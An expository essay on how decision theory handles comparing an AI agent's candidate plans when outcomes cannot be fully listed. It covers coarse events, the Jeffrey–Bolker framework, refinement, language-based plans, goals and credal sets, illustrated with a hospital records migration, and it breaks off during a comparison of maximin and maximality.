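# Evaluating AI agents' candidate plans when outcomes cannot be enumerated

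## What comparing plans requires, and why outcomes cannot always be listed

Plan evaluation means comparing possible courses of action before anyone carries them out. An AI agent may draft several candidate plans for a task, and one must then be chosen. A *plan* here is either a fixed sequence of actions or a rule for choosing actions as events unfold. The *evaluator* compares the plans, and may be a person, a program, a learned model or a part of the agent itself. An *outcome* is what happens if the agent carries out the plan, described in whatever detail the evaluator can manage.

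### The standard method

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, has a standard method for this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets it out, the evaluator lists the available plans, the *states* (things outside the decision-maker's control that affect the result) and the outcome that each plan produces in each state. It then gives every outcome a value and a probability under each plan. The *expected value* of a plan is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its probability:

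$$EV(\text{plan}) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{plan}) \times V(o)$$

The plan with the highest expected value wins.

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new computer system, and an agent proposes two plans. Plan A switches everything over in one weekend. Plan B moves one ward at a time while the old system keeps running. Success under plan B is worth a little less because staff spend months using two systems, but failure does less harm because the old system is still running.

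| Plan | Success | Failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one weekend | probability 0.90, value 10 | probability 0.10, value −30 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| B: ward by ward | probability 0.97, value 8 | probability 0.03, value −20 | 7.76 − 0.6 = 7.16 |

Plan B's expected value is higher by 1.16. The values must reflect how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. If success under plan B were worth 6.5 instead of 8, the four outcomes would keep the same order, but plan B's expected value would drop to about 5.7 and plan A would rank higher. The evaluator can multiply every value by the same positive number, or add the same amount to all of them, without changing the ranking of the plans.

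The meaning of "the probability of an outcome given a plan" is also disputed. On the evidential reading, it is how likely the outcome is after learning that the agent has chosen the plan. On the causal reading, it is the total probability of the states in which the plan would cause the outcome. The two differ when the agent's choice is evidence about the state. For example, if agents tend to choose a weekend switch only in hospitals with tidy data, then choosing plan A is evidence of tidy data. This evidence counts in plan A's favor on the evidential reading but not on the causal one. The numbers above are based on the assumption that there is no such link, so both readings give the same answer.

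### Real problems arrive without a table

The arithmetic is easy once the table exists, but decision theorists have long known that often there is no such table. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book laid the foundations of modern decision theory, held that the theory was valid only in what he called small worlds. Binmore recalls in *Making decisions in large worlds* that Savage used two proverbs to explain the distinction. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world there are bridges you cannot cross before you come to them.

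In Savage's omelette example, five good eggs are in the bowl and the sixth may be rotten, so there are two states and a few outcomes. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* compares this with a couple hiring a nanny, where a complete state would have to specify how every candidate would perform on every measure that might matter to the parents. Its other case is President Clinton deciding whether to intervene in Bosnia, where any list of outcomes or states is "bound to be incomplete".

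If the states don't come with the problem, someone has to construct them. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suppose that people do this while deliberating, by asking how choice A differs from choice B and in what circumstances A would turn out better. For the hospital, the answers involve the quality of the data conversion and the number of trained staff on duty that weekend, but not irrelevant facts such as the price of copper. This is a sensible way to build a table, but the result depends on which circumstances the evaluator happens to think of and how finely it divides them.

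### Four reasons the table may be out of reach

The most familiar obstacle is the number of possible outcomes. If a migration has 20 steps and each step can turn out in 10 ways, there are 10^20 possible histories, and a computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, studied problems in which a state is a combination of yes-or-no facts, so 30 facts give about a billion states. Their toy example has two facts, whether there is a moat and whether there is a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. An attempt at the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. With two actions, it is better to skip the moat, because two attempts at the castle work with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, while digging once and then building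 works with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8.

With four states, the calculation takes two lines. For compactly described problems in general, Littman and his co-authors proved that evaluating even a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete. Problems in PP amount to asking whether more than half of an exponentially large set of cases come out "yes", and nobody knows a fast method for the hardest of them. This difficulty arises in checking one plan exactly, before any search for a better one.

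A short list can also fail if its entries are too vague to have a value. "Failure" in the hospital table covers both a Monday of slow logins and a lost allergy record that kills a patient. The −30 is at best an average over such cases. If 90% of failures have a value of −5 and 10% have a value of −255, the average is −30. If the split is 80% and 20% instead, the average is −55 and plan A's expected value falls from 6 to 3.5, even though the probability of failure is unchanged. "The migration fails" is a *coarse description*, one that many different detailed outcomes satisfy. Splitting it into more specific descriptions is called *refinement*.

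A planner can refine an entry only if it is already on the list. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, distinguishes coarse entries from missing ones with the example of a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner's list covers tsunamis coarsely if it includes "a tsunami" without dividing it into tsunamis from the east, west, north or south, but omits them if the planner never thinks of tsunamis. Dietrich points out that both defects can affect the list of outcomes as well as the list of states.

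*Unawareness* is not having conceived of a possibility, as opposed to being unsure whether it will happen. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who must decide whether to release a moth that may eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her decision table has two states: the moth eats the cactus or it doesn't. It leaves out the chance that the moth becomes a pest and eats native plants, and it leaves out other options, such as a targeted chemical. The moth did eradicate the cactus in Australia in the 1920s, but other imported pest controls there ended badly, so this success is poor evidence that the table was complete. Some such gaps are mere absent-mindedness, but others come from a lack of concepts. The early industrialists could not have listed a global greenhouse effect, because the idea was beyond the science of their day.

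Unawareness also undermines the probabilities already in the table. Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, trace this objection to the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Probabilities over a list must add up to 1, so any probability given to a sixth possibility must come from the other five. The hospital's 0.90 and 0.10 already add up to 1, so unless the evaluator adds a catch-all entry for unlisted outcomes, no probability is left for a migration that goes perfectly but also gives ransomware a route to the infusion pumps.

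Finally, an evaluator might have every relevant concept and still be unable to hold an accurate model of the world, partly because it is part of the world it is modelling. An exact model would have to contain the evaluator, and an agent can't fit inside its own head, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) put it in *Embedded Agency*. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a formal version of this argument in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a finite machine inside an environment that can run any program, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple local rule. The agent's finite internal state limits its capacity, and making the agent bigger raises that limit but still leaves it with less capacity than the environment.

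Other agents make outcomes harder to list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment in an enormous class, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is outside that class, so when two AIXI agents share a world, each faces an environment missing from its own hypotheses. This violates *realizability*, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses under consideration, and the theoretical guarantees that depend on that assumption no longer apply. People also respond to the hospital's plans. Nurses who hear about the weekend switch start keeping paper copies, and the supplier revises its support prices once it learns which plan the hospital prefers. Svetlova and van Elst recount that Shackle called economic decisions "crucial experiments" because they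 change the conditions under which people made them.

### Why one remedy will not do

The best approach depends on why the outcomes cannot be listed. If the only problem is that there are too many, the evaluator has a full description of the problem but lacks the time to go through every outcome, so it can sample them instead. Littman and colleagues note that drawing one random next state is easy in the same domains where computing the exact sum is so hard.

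Sampling doesn't help with a vague entry, because every sampled failure receives the same doubtful value of −30. The entry needs to be refined into more specific outcomes, or given a value that partly accounts for the mixture of outcomes it covers. But splitting each of the 10 results per step into 10 finer ones increases the number of histories from 10^20 to 10^40.

Neither technique covers a possibility that nobody has conceived. If a migration simulator doesn't model ransomware, none of its million runs will include an attack, and their average will still look reassuringly precise. It is more promising to use records of how often earlier lists turned out to be incomplete, and to favor plans that can be reversed. Keeping the old system running is attractive partly for this reason. When the world is too complex for any available model to capture fully, the evaluator can use a model that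 predicts only some features, or a set of probability distributions (a *credal set*) instead of a single one.

### Ranking versus prediction

An evaluator can choose the better plan without a correct table. It gives each plan a number, its *score*, and only has to give the better plan the higher score. Suppose the true values of the hospital plans are 6 for plan A and 7.16 for plan B. An evaluator that underrates both by 3 still picks plan B, because equal errors cancel when the scores are compared. An evaluator that overrates plan A by 0.6 and underrates plan B by 0.6 scores them 6.6 and 6.56 and picks plan A, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

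Robotics offers a real example of the harmless kind. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) turned a video generator into a *world model*, a model that predicts what follows from an action. They used it to test eight versions of a robot's control policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, then repeated the trials on real robots. The predicted success rates were too low, but they ranked the eight policies in very nearly the right order.

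Rankings can also be wrong. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports tests of three robot policies inside five world models. When the models generated video in only two sampling steps, some ranked the Octo policy above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. An evaluator's good record on ordinary plans is therefore only weak evidence that it will rank unusual plans correctly.

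Accurate prediction does not guarantee a good ranking either. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while irrelevant objects move about. They compared two models whose total prediction error differed by 1%. The agent succeeded in 97% of attempts with the model whose errors were in the irrelevant details, but in 37% with the model whose errors were mostly about the agent, the key and the door. Over 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with planning success, compared with −0.84 for error on the details that mattered. But the researchers knew which details mattered because they had built the world. When they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model instead, the attempt failed. Relevance also changes with the task. A colour marker that was decorative in one task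 showed which of two goals was safe in another, and the order of the models reversed.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the error differently, into a part common to all candidate plans from the same starting point and a part that varies from plan to plan. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the plan-specific part gave a better ranking of the plans than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error.

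An error common to all plans cancels when it is in their scores, but it can change the ranking when it is in the predicted states from which the evaluator computes those scores. Suppose the goal is at position 0 and two plans would actually end at 1 and −2, so the first ends closer. If both predictions are too high by 1, the predicted positions are 2 and −1, and the second plan looks closer. In a separate experiment with another model, Min and colleagues found that correcting the common part of the error helped more on two tasks.

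How much an evaluator must be able to predict depends on the range of goals it has to serve. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved two results, one for each end of that range. The first concerns an agent that chooses perfectly, but only for goals that its very next action must achieve. Its choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for the probabilities that govern its environment, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from them. The agent has to know which action is best, but it need not know how good that action is.

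Now take an agent that copes with every goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals, and whose chance of success always falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction $\delta$. From its choices alone one can recover the probability $P$ of any one-step change in the environment, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the error is at most 0.1, even though the agent may do only half as well as it could. The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Each choice shows which alternative is more likely to succeed, and enough of these comparisons yield a close estimate of the probability. The theorem covers finite environments that the agent observes fully and whose rules stay fixed, and a hospital is much less orderly. But an evaluator that reliably ranked actions for any long-range goal would amount to an agent of this kind,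 so its rankings would contain accurate predictions even if nobody had asked for them. An evaluator that only compares two ways of moving one hospital's records can work with much less predictive knowledge.

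## Placing values on coarse events instead of complete outcomes

Nobody can describe an outcome in full detail, so every practical decision uses coarse values like the hospital's single value for "the migration fails". It is hard to know when a coarse value is good enough to base a choice on.

### Small worlds and finer ones

In Savage's theory, a state includes everything relevant, and a consequence settles everything the decision-maker cares about. Savage knew that people don't decide in this way. Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that Savage therefore distinguished *grand-world* problems, whose consequences are specific in every respect that matters, from *small-world* problems, whose states and consequences are coarse. Savage built the theory for grand worlds, but allowed people to use it in a small world if the coarse decision table had properties close enough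 to those of the detailed one.

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for instance, might list only two events, rain and sunshine. A finer table would divide rain into rain with strong wind, when an umbrella is little use, and rain without it. The small-world verdict, reached from the two-event table, is sound if carrying the umbrella is also the better choice in the finer table.

Two conditions matter most for applying the theory to a small world. The choice of plan must not change the probabilities of the states, and the value of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it occurs. Bradley shows that an ordinary decision table can easily break both. Suppose someone considering health insurance lists two states, good and poor health, and describes the consequences as amounts of income. Money may be worth more to a sick person, who has to pay for help, or less, because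 illness makes it harder to enjoy. Insured people may also take less care of their health, so buying the policy can change the probability of illness. The buyer could describe the consequences more fully by including the help that family, charities and the state would give. But a fuller description makes it harder to know which consequence would follow in each state, and Savage's theory requires exactly one. Bradley thinks people can often meet each requirement separately but would find it very difficult to meet them all at once.

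Savage's test is also somewhat circular. An evaluator uses a small world because it cannot draw up the finer table, so it can hardly check the small world against that table. The reply is that the finer table serves only as a standard. A coarse judgement is rational only if it matches the one the evaluator would reach by describing the situation in more detail. The evaluator can work towards that standard by making its coarse judgements fit whatever finer ones it does make. The encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* credits the philosopher James Joyce with achieving Savage's aim along these lines. Joyce attaches probabilities and values to propositions, and calculates expected value by a rule that gives the same answer however one divides up the states.

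Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, is more sceptical of the whole exercise. He argues that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use inside them. On this view, an expected-value analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be good. If he is right, a finer table is another constructed argument, and it can be worse than the coarse one when the evaluator has to guess most of its entries.

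### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

Joyce built on a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In it, plans, states and outcomes are all propositions, such as "the hospital switches over in one weekend" or "a patient's record goes missing". If X and Y are propositions, so are "X and Y", "X or Y" and "not X". A plan is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. An *event* is whatever a proposition describes, and is only as detailed as the proposition.

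The evaluator gives values directly to events. If X and Y cannot both happen, their values must fit together like this:

$$V(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,V(X) + P(Y)\,V(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

Here $P(X)$ is the evaluator's probability for X, and $V(X)$ is how good the evaluator would expect things to be if it learned that X was true. The value of "X or Y" is therefore an average of the two values, with more weight on the more probable event, so it can't fall outside the range between them. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. This person must rank visiting one or the other between a sure visit to the first and a sure visit to the second.

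The formula comes from treating $P(X)V(X)$ as event X's contribution to the total. Contributions and probabilities both add across incompatible events, so the value of a combined event is its total contribution divided by its total probability. Bolker proved that such a pair of quantities can represent any preferences that rank all the events, place "X or Y" between X and Y, and meet two further technical conditions. One makes it possible to tell from preferences alone when two events are equally probable, and the other rules out sudden jumps in value.

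The formula does not refer to complete worlds. The framework rules them out by assuming that every event can be split further, since a complete world would be an event with nothing left to specify. For example, "The migration fails and somebody notices within a day" can be divided by the hour, by the ward affected or by who notices, and each part can be divided again. Mathematicians call such a system of events *atomless*.

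Assigning a probability and a value to every event in an atomless system is also a large idealization, because the evaluator would have to hold infinitely many judgements. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes a more realistic agent, which has judgements only about a coarse part of the system and extends them by splitting one event at a time. The formula works at any level of detail, so this agent can use it without splitting events any further.

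The framework is also less demanding than Savage's in some respects. Savage's theory requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that this includes an act that starts a nuclear war if it rains and causes an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey and Bolker let the evaluator leave out whatever it considers impossible. They also drop both conditions that caused trouble in the health insurance example, so the buyer can value "full income in poor health" as a single event and can let the probability of poor health depend on the purchase. Jeffrey interpreted that probability evidentially, but the framework also allows a causal interpretation.

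### A split that reverses a ranking

Suppose the hospital's evaluator accounted only for slow logins and some retyping, and so valued a failure of plan A, the weekend switch, at −10 instead of −30. Plan A would then score 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−10) = 8, higher than the 7.16 for plan B, the ward-by-ward move.

Someone now asks how long a failure might go unnoticed. The evaluator splits the event in two and values each part:

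| Event under plan A | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.90 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Failure, caught within a day | 0.08 | −15 | −1.2 |
| Failure, not caught within a day | 0.02 | −90 | −1.8 |

The formula gives failure a value of (−1.2 − 1.8) / 0.10 = −30. Plan A's value falls to 6, so plan B is now ahead. Strictly, each event in the formula also includes the hospital's choice of plan A, but the probability of that choice appears in every term and cancels.

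The evaluator could have noticed a mistake without the probabilities, because an average of −15 and −90 has to lie between them, and −10 does not. But the formula shows only that the three values are inconsistent, not which of them are wrong. An evaluator that was sure of −10 could conclude that it had exaggerated the harm of the two kinds of failure. The finer values deserve more trust here because "failure, not caught within a day" brings to mind wrong doses and missing allergy warnings, while the original description suggested only an annoying Monday.

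By the same arithmetic, plan A beats plan B only if the value of its failure is above −18.4. If a failure is worth −15 when caught within a day and −90 otherwise, plan A wins only if fewer than about 1 in 22 of its failures go uncaught for longer than a day. The evaluator can therefore stop refining once it is confident that the true share is higher than that. It should also look at plan B's failures, because it may have overlooked bad outcomes there too. But plan B fails only 3% of the time, so the value of its failure would have to drop from −20 to below about −59 before plan A was ahead again.

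The evaluator can check its answer by splitting plan A's failures differently. Suppose it divides them into those that affect pharmacy records, with probability 0.04 and value −60, and those that don't, with probability 0.06 and value −10. The weighted average is again −30. If it had been −20, at least one number in one of the two splits would have to change. Joyce wanted every split to give the same answer, and an evaluator can test this on a few splits, though not on all of them. Agreement doesn't prove that the value is right, since the evaluator may have overlooked the same harm both times.

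### When more detail is worth its cost

London and Mohseni's *refinement reflection principle* turns the idea of matching finer judgements into a rule that an evaluator can apply before splitting. The current value of a plan should equal the average of the values that the evaluator thinks it might give the plan after splitting it. The later value may differ, but the evaluator should not be able to predict whether it will be higher or lower. If earlier reviews showed that the hospital's values for failure nearly always got worse on closer inspection, then −10 would violate the principle, and the evaluator should lower it before doing any splitting.

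They then prove that splitting the best available plan raises expected value, provided that thinking does not itself reduce value, the evaluator obeys the principle, and it is uncertain about the parts. Splitting helps because the agent can choose between the parts. For example, plan B, valued at 7.16, can be split by whether the quietest or the busiest ward moves first. Suppose the evaluator will value one version at 8.16 and the other at 6.16, but has not yet worked out which is which. The average is still 7.16, but after the analysis the agent can pick the version worth 8.16, so the analysis raises expected value by 1.

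The split of plan A's failures was different, because nobody can choose whether staff notice an error. It gave the agent no new option and only helped it see that plan B was better. To get a new option from the split, the hospital would have to add a way of detecting errors to a plan, for instance by auditing a sample of records on the Sunday night.

Thinking takes effort, so London and Mohseni also give a rule for when to stop. If each further split is expected to bring less than the one before, the agent should continue as long as the expected gain is at least as large as the value of the effort. With expected gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and effort valued at 0.4 per split, it should make two splits and stop, for a net gain of 0.7. This rule is sensible, but the evaluator has to know roughly what the next split will bring. Gains also may not shrink steadily, since the question about unnoticed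 errors might have been the tenth one asked, after nine that changed nothing.

A split can sometimes remove a conflict between values. Suppose plan A is cheaper and plan B is safer, and the hospital has no agreed way to trade money against safety. Splitting plan A might reveal a version that is both the cheapest and the safest of the available options, so nobody has to settle the trade-off. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability, but they assume that such a version is among the possible results of the split. Their proof is therefore only a reason to look for such a version before arguing about weights.

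### Does an agent need values for whole worlds?

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that an agent does not need complete worlds. This goes further than accepting event values as a practical method, since someone could do that and still think that the real values belong to worlds and that an event's value is just an average over the worlds in it. The paper argues against a view Demski calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, an agent's preferences are a function that assigns a number to each world, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

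Demski's first objection is that if worlds are arrangements of quarks and an agent cares about beauty or consciousness, such a function needs a way to detect them in arrangements of quarks. An agent that values events can instead start from things it can think about. The hospital's evaluator can put a value on "a patient receives the wrong dose" without knowing how to describe that in particle physics, and it doesn't need new values when physicists revise their theories.

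The other complaint is about computability, which Demski illustrates with a button. The agent gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. A world can be written as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. A program can search for the 1 and output 10 when it finds it. But if the string is all zeros, the program never stops, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1. So no program can compute this utility function for every world, even though the preference is easy to understand.

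An agent that values events needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it updates each day. Suppose it starts with probability 1/2 for never pressing, 1/4 for pressing on day 1, 1/8 for day 2, and so on. The expected value is 0 at the start. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing falls to 1/3 and the expected value to about −3.3. After two days, the probability is 1/5 and the expected value is −6. Each update takes only simple arithmetic, and the agent never evaluates an infinite history. Demski notes that this agent would press the button immediately, because doing so guarantees a value of 10.

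In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematical theory of agents, agrees that defining preferences in terms of fundamental physics is a real problem. But she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker offer at most a hint of a solution. A full one would have to specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change their values, and prove something useful about agents that work this way. She also thinks it is unnecessary to give up utility functions, because her own theory, infra-Bayesianism, keeps them and still handles the physics problem, though with caveats.

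Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs preferences like the one about the button, and she shows that valuing events doesn't always make such preferences manageable. Suppose a computer program is chosen at random by coin flips, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. This process is easy to simulate for any number of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed equals the probability that a random program eventually halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary accuracy. Demski's example worked because the starting probabilities were simple enough to add up.

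Demski later conceded that he had included computability in his description of the opposing view partly for convenience, to make several points at once. Those points are separable. Kosoy's counterexample does not refute the argument that an evaluator can value "a wrong dose" directly, and this is the argument that matters for the hospital, whose migration will be over in months. Her complaint that the framework doesn't explain where the values come from also applies to the hospital. The formula showed that −10 was inconsistent with the finer values, but the −15 and the −90 came from somebody's knowledge of hospitals. Demski hoped to fill part of this gap with logical induction, a way of forming expectations that a bettor cannot easily exploit.

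### Plans as descriptions

Jeffrey and Bolker's evaluator still starts with a set of propositions, each with a clear meaning. An agent's plans are usually written as text, which can be vague or misleading. Blume and colleagues start with the text itself. In their theory, a plan is a small program made from basic actions and yes-or-no tests, such as "if the trial conversion finds no errors, switch in one weekend; otherwise move ward by ward". They assume the agent can compare such programs. They prove that if its preferences satisfy a consistency condition called cancellation, one can construct from them a set of states, a set of outcomes, probabilities and values under which the agent is choosing by expected value, so the states and outcomes need not be specified in advance.

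In a simple case of cancellation, suppose the hospital prefers "if the trial is clean, switch in one weekend; otherwise postpone" to "if the trial is clean, move ward by ward; otherwise postpone". Then it must also prefer the weekend switch when "otherwise postpone" is replaced by "otherwise cancel" in both plans. The two plans in each comparison do the same thing after a failed trial, so that part shouldn't affect which is better. The full condition extends the same balancing to longer lists of plans.

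Because the plans are text, the theory can describe agents that respond to wording. Blume and colleagues use a well-known experiment on the treatment of lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years, while with radiation all 100 live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Another group read the same figures as deaths: 10 and 66 for surgery, 0 and 78 for radiation. In the first group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. The two versions are identical in a table of outcomes. In the theory, "90 live" and "10 die" are separate tests, and an agent treats them as equivalent only if it has accepted a rule connecting them. An evaluator that reads plans written by an agent could also be swayed by wording, and an easy way to check is to reword a plan and see whether its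 score changes.

A plan's description can also leave out most of what the plan involves. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) deals with this by allowing actions of the form "make it true that...". For example, a policy-maker might consider making the minimum wage $15, which specifies the wage but not whether businesses close or employers automate jobs. A *selection function* fills in the missing details by picking, for each starting state, the "closest" state in which the description is true. Some philosophers interpret sentences about what would have happened if things had been different in much the same way. The agent determines which state counts as closest, and an observer can infer this from the agent's preferences. If the agent is indifferent between "bring in our own technicians or the supplier's" and "bring in our own technicians", the model treats the version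 with the hospital's own technicians as at least as close as the version with the supplier's.

This helps explain some disagreements. Two managers may have the same values and the same beliefs about the state of the data, yet rank the plans differently because one reads "switch in one weekend" as including extra staff and the other doesn't. Adding a line about staffing to the plan will help them, whereas more argument about probabilities won't.

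Unlike the Jeffrey–Bolker average, the selection function picks a single result for each starting state, so any uncertainty about the result has to come from uncertainty about the starting state. This can leave out rare harms. If the evaluator's states don't distinguish a hospital with hidden faults in its data from one without, "switch in one weekend" leads to the same result in both, and the calculation leaves out the 2% chance of an unnoticed failure.

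Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, extended the model to plans with any number of steps, such as calling a friend and then walking to a café, or the reverse. They admit that the cancellation condition is powerful but not very intuitive, and they hope to break it into simpler ones. In this version, the condition also requires the agent to treat logically equivalent descriptions alike, which real readers of plans often don't.

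All three results start from preferences the agent already has, so an evaluator with no view on two plans cannot use them to choose between the plans. It can use them to check whether its existing rankings are consistent with one another and to work out what it must be assuming about the details. The results also save less detail than they seem to. The 2021 theorem needs preferences over actions that settle every basic proposition in the language, and the number of such descriptions doubles with every proposition added. Each description is complete only relative to the language and so is far less detailed than a complete world, but a rich language still has too many of them to go through.

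### Goals

The coarsest judgement in common use is a goal, such as "all records are on the new system by Monday". A goal divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) show that people can have a goal and still prefer some outcomes that fail it to some that satisfy it. Their example is the hungry monkey of early AI planning research, whose goal is to have bananas. Some outcomes with bananas are worse than many outcomes without them, for instance if the bananas are bad or the monkey slips on a peel.

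Wellman and Doyle define a goal instead as something preferred to its opposite *other things equal*. One describes each outcome by whether the goal holds and by everything else that matters, called the residual. The proposition is a goal if, for every residual $r$ that can occur both with it and without it,

$$(\text{goal holds}, r) \succeq (\text{goal fails}, r)$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". The monkey would rather have the bananas than not, given the same peel on the floor and the same luck afterwards.

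Whether something is a goal can depend on how one describes the residual, meaning the other facts that are held equal. Suppose a person prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. If "out in the rain" is one of the residual facts, wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because the preference changes with the weather. But suppose the residual facts are instead "wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain" and "not wearing one and not out in the rain". When the person isn't out in the rain, putting on the coat changes both facts, so other things are never equal. That leaves only comparisons in the rain, where the person prefers the coat, so wearing a raincoat qualifies as a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest stating the condition as part of the goal, or using the more basic goal of staying dry.

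Their definition explains why a plan that achieves its goals can still be the wrong choice. Finishing by Monday is better than finishing later, all else being equal, but the plan that finishes by Monday is also more likely to fail. Plan A meets the deadline and has an expected value of 6, while plan B misses it and has 7.16. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an event's value reflects whatever tends to come with the event, which their definition of a goal deliberately leaves out.

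Planning programs have a related problem when they break a goal into parts. "The new system is running and the old one is off" may be a good goal for the hospital, while "the old one is off" is bad to achieve by itself. Wellman and Doyle prove that the parts of a compound goal need not be goals, so a planner that gives credit for each completed part can reward a step that makes matters worse.

Goals also leave many plans unranked. When the results of plans are certain, goals alone can show that one plan is at least as good as another only if it achieves every goal the other does and leaves the same residual. Plans A and B differ in cost, disruption to the wards and how long the old system stays available, so the hospital cannot choose between them using only a list of goals. It would still have to judge how much a missed deadline matters compared with an error that nobody notices for a week.

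## Partial models that leave some probabilities open

The hospital's table gives plan A, the weekend switch, a failure probability of exactly 0.10. An evaluator that knows of a few similar migrations might be confident that the true figure lies between 0.02 and 0.2, yet have no reason to favor any number in that range. The standard method requires a single number, so the evaluator would have to make one up. The evaluator could instead keep the range and compare the plans across all of it.

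### How a Bayesian evaluator becomes confidently wrong

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis it considers, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that best predict what it observes. This works well if the prior gives the true world a positive probability, a condition called *realizability*. The evaluator's predictions then eventually match the true world.

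If realizability fails, the evaluator may still find a decent approximation, or it may never find one. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows both cases with an evaluator that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and initially treats every bias as equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, its probability for heads on the next flip is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the evaluator's probability of heads settles near 1/2, which misses the pattern but is right on average. Suppose instead that the runs double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After those 15 flips the evaluator has seen 5 heads and 10 tails, so it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 0.65, but the next 16 flips are all heads. It then gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next 32 flips are all tails.

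More data only makes the evaluator more confident. After about a million flips, it is almost certain that the coin lands heads a third of the time, to within 0.002, but one run later it is just as certain that the figure is two thirds.

An engineer who knew about the doubling runs could add them to the hypotheses, but Kosoy argues in an interview with Filan (2021) that no such repair can be complete. The evaluator has to compute what each hypothesis predicts, so it can only use hypotheses that are easier to compute than the evaluator itself, and the real world is much harder to compute. She describes giving all the probability to easy hypotheses as a "dogmatic belief" that the world is easy to compute.

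### Hypotheses with gaps

Kosoy's remedy is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose the world produces an endless string of bits, and one hypothesis is that every bit in an even position is 0. This leaves the bits in odd positions open. Mathematically, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that give probability 1 to every even-position bit being 0, including distributions that no computer could calculate.

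Such a set is called a credal set. It is usually defined as closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. With only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.02 to 0.2 for the failure of plan A.

Putting a prior over the members of the set and averaging them produces a single distribution again, with a definite probability for every odd bit. An evaluator that averaged evenly over the range for plan A would get 0.11, and it would then choose between the plans exactly as if thousands of past migrations had established that figure.

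A credal set still has to contain the true distribution, so it weakens the realizability assumption without removing it. It also describes only the outcomes on the evaluator's list, so probability intervals for outcomes nobody has conceived need a separate justification.

### Maximin and maximality

If plan A fails with probability $p$, its expected value is $10(1-p) - 30p = 10 - 40p$. If plan B, the ward-by-ward move, fails with probability $q$, its expected value is $8 - 28q$. Suppose $q$ is between 0.01 and 0.05.

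| Plan | Failure probability | Highest expected value | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one weekend | 0.02 to 0.2 | 9.2 | 2 |
| B: ward by ward | 0.01 to 0.05 | 7.72 | 6.6 |

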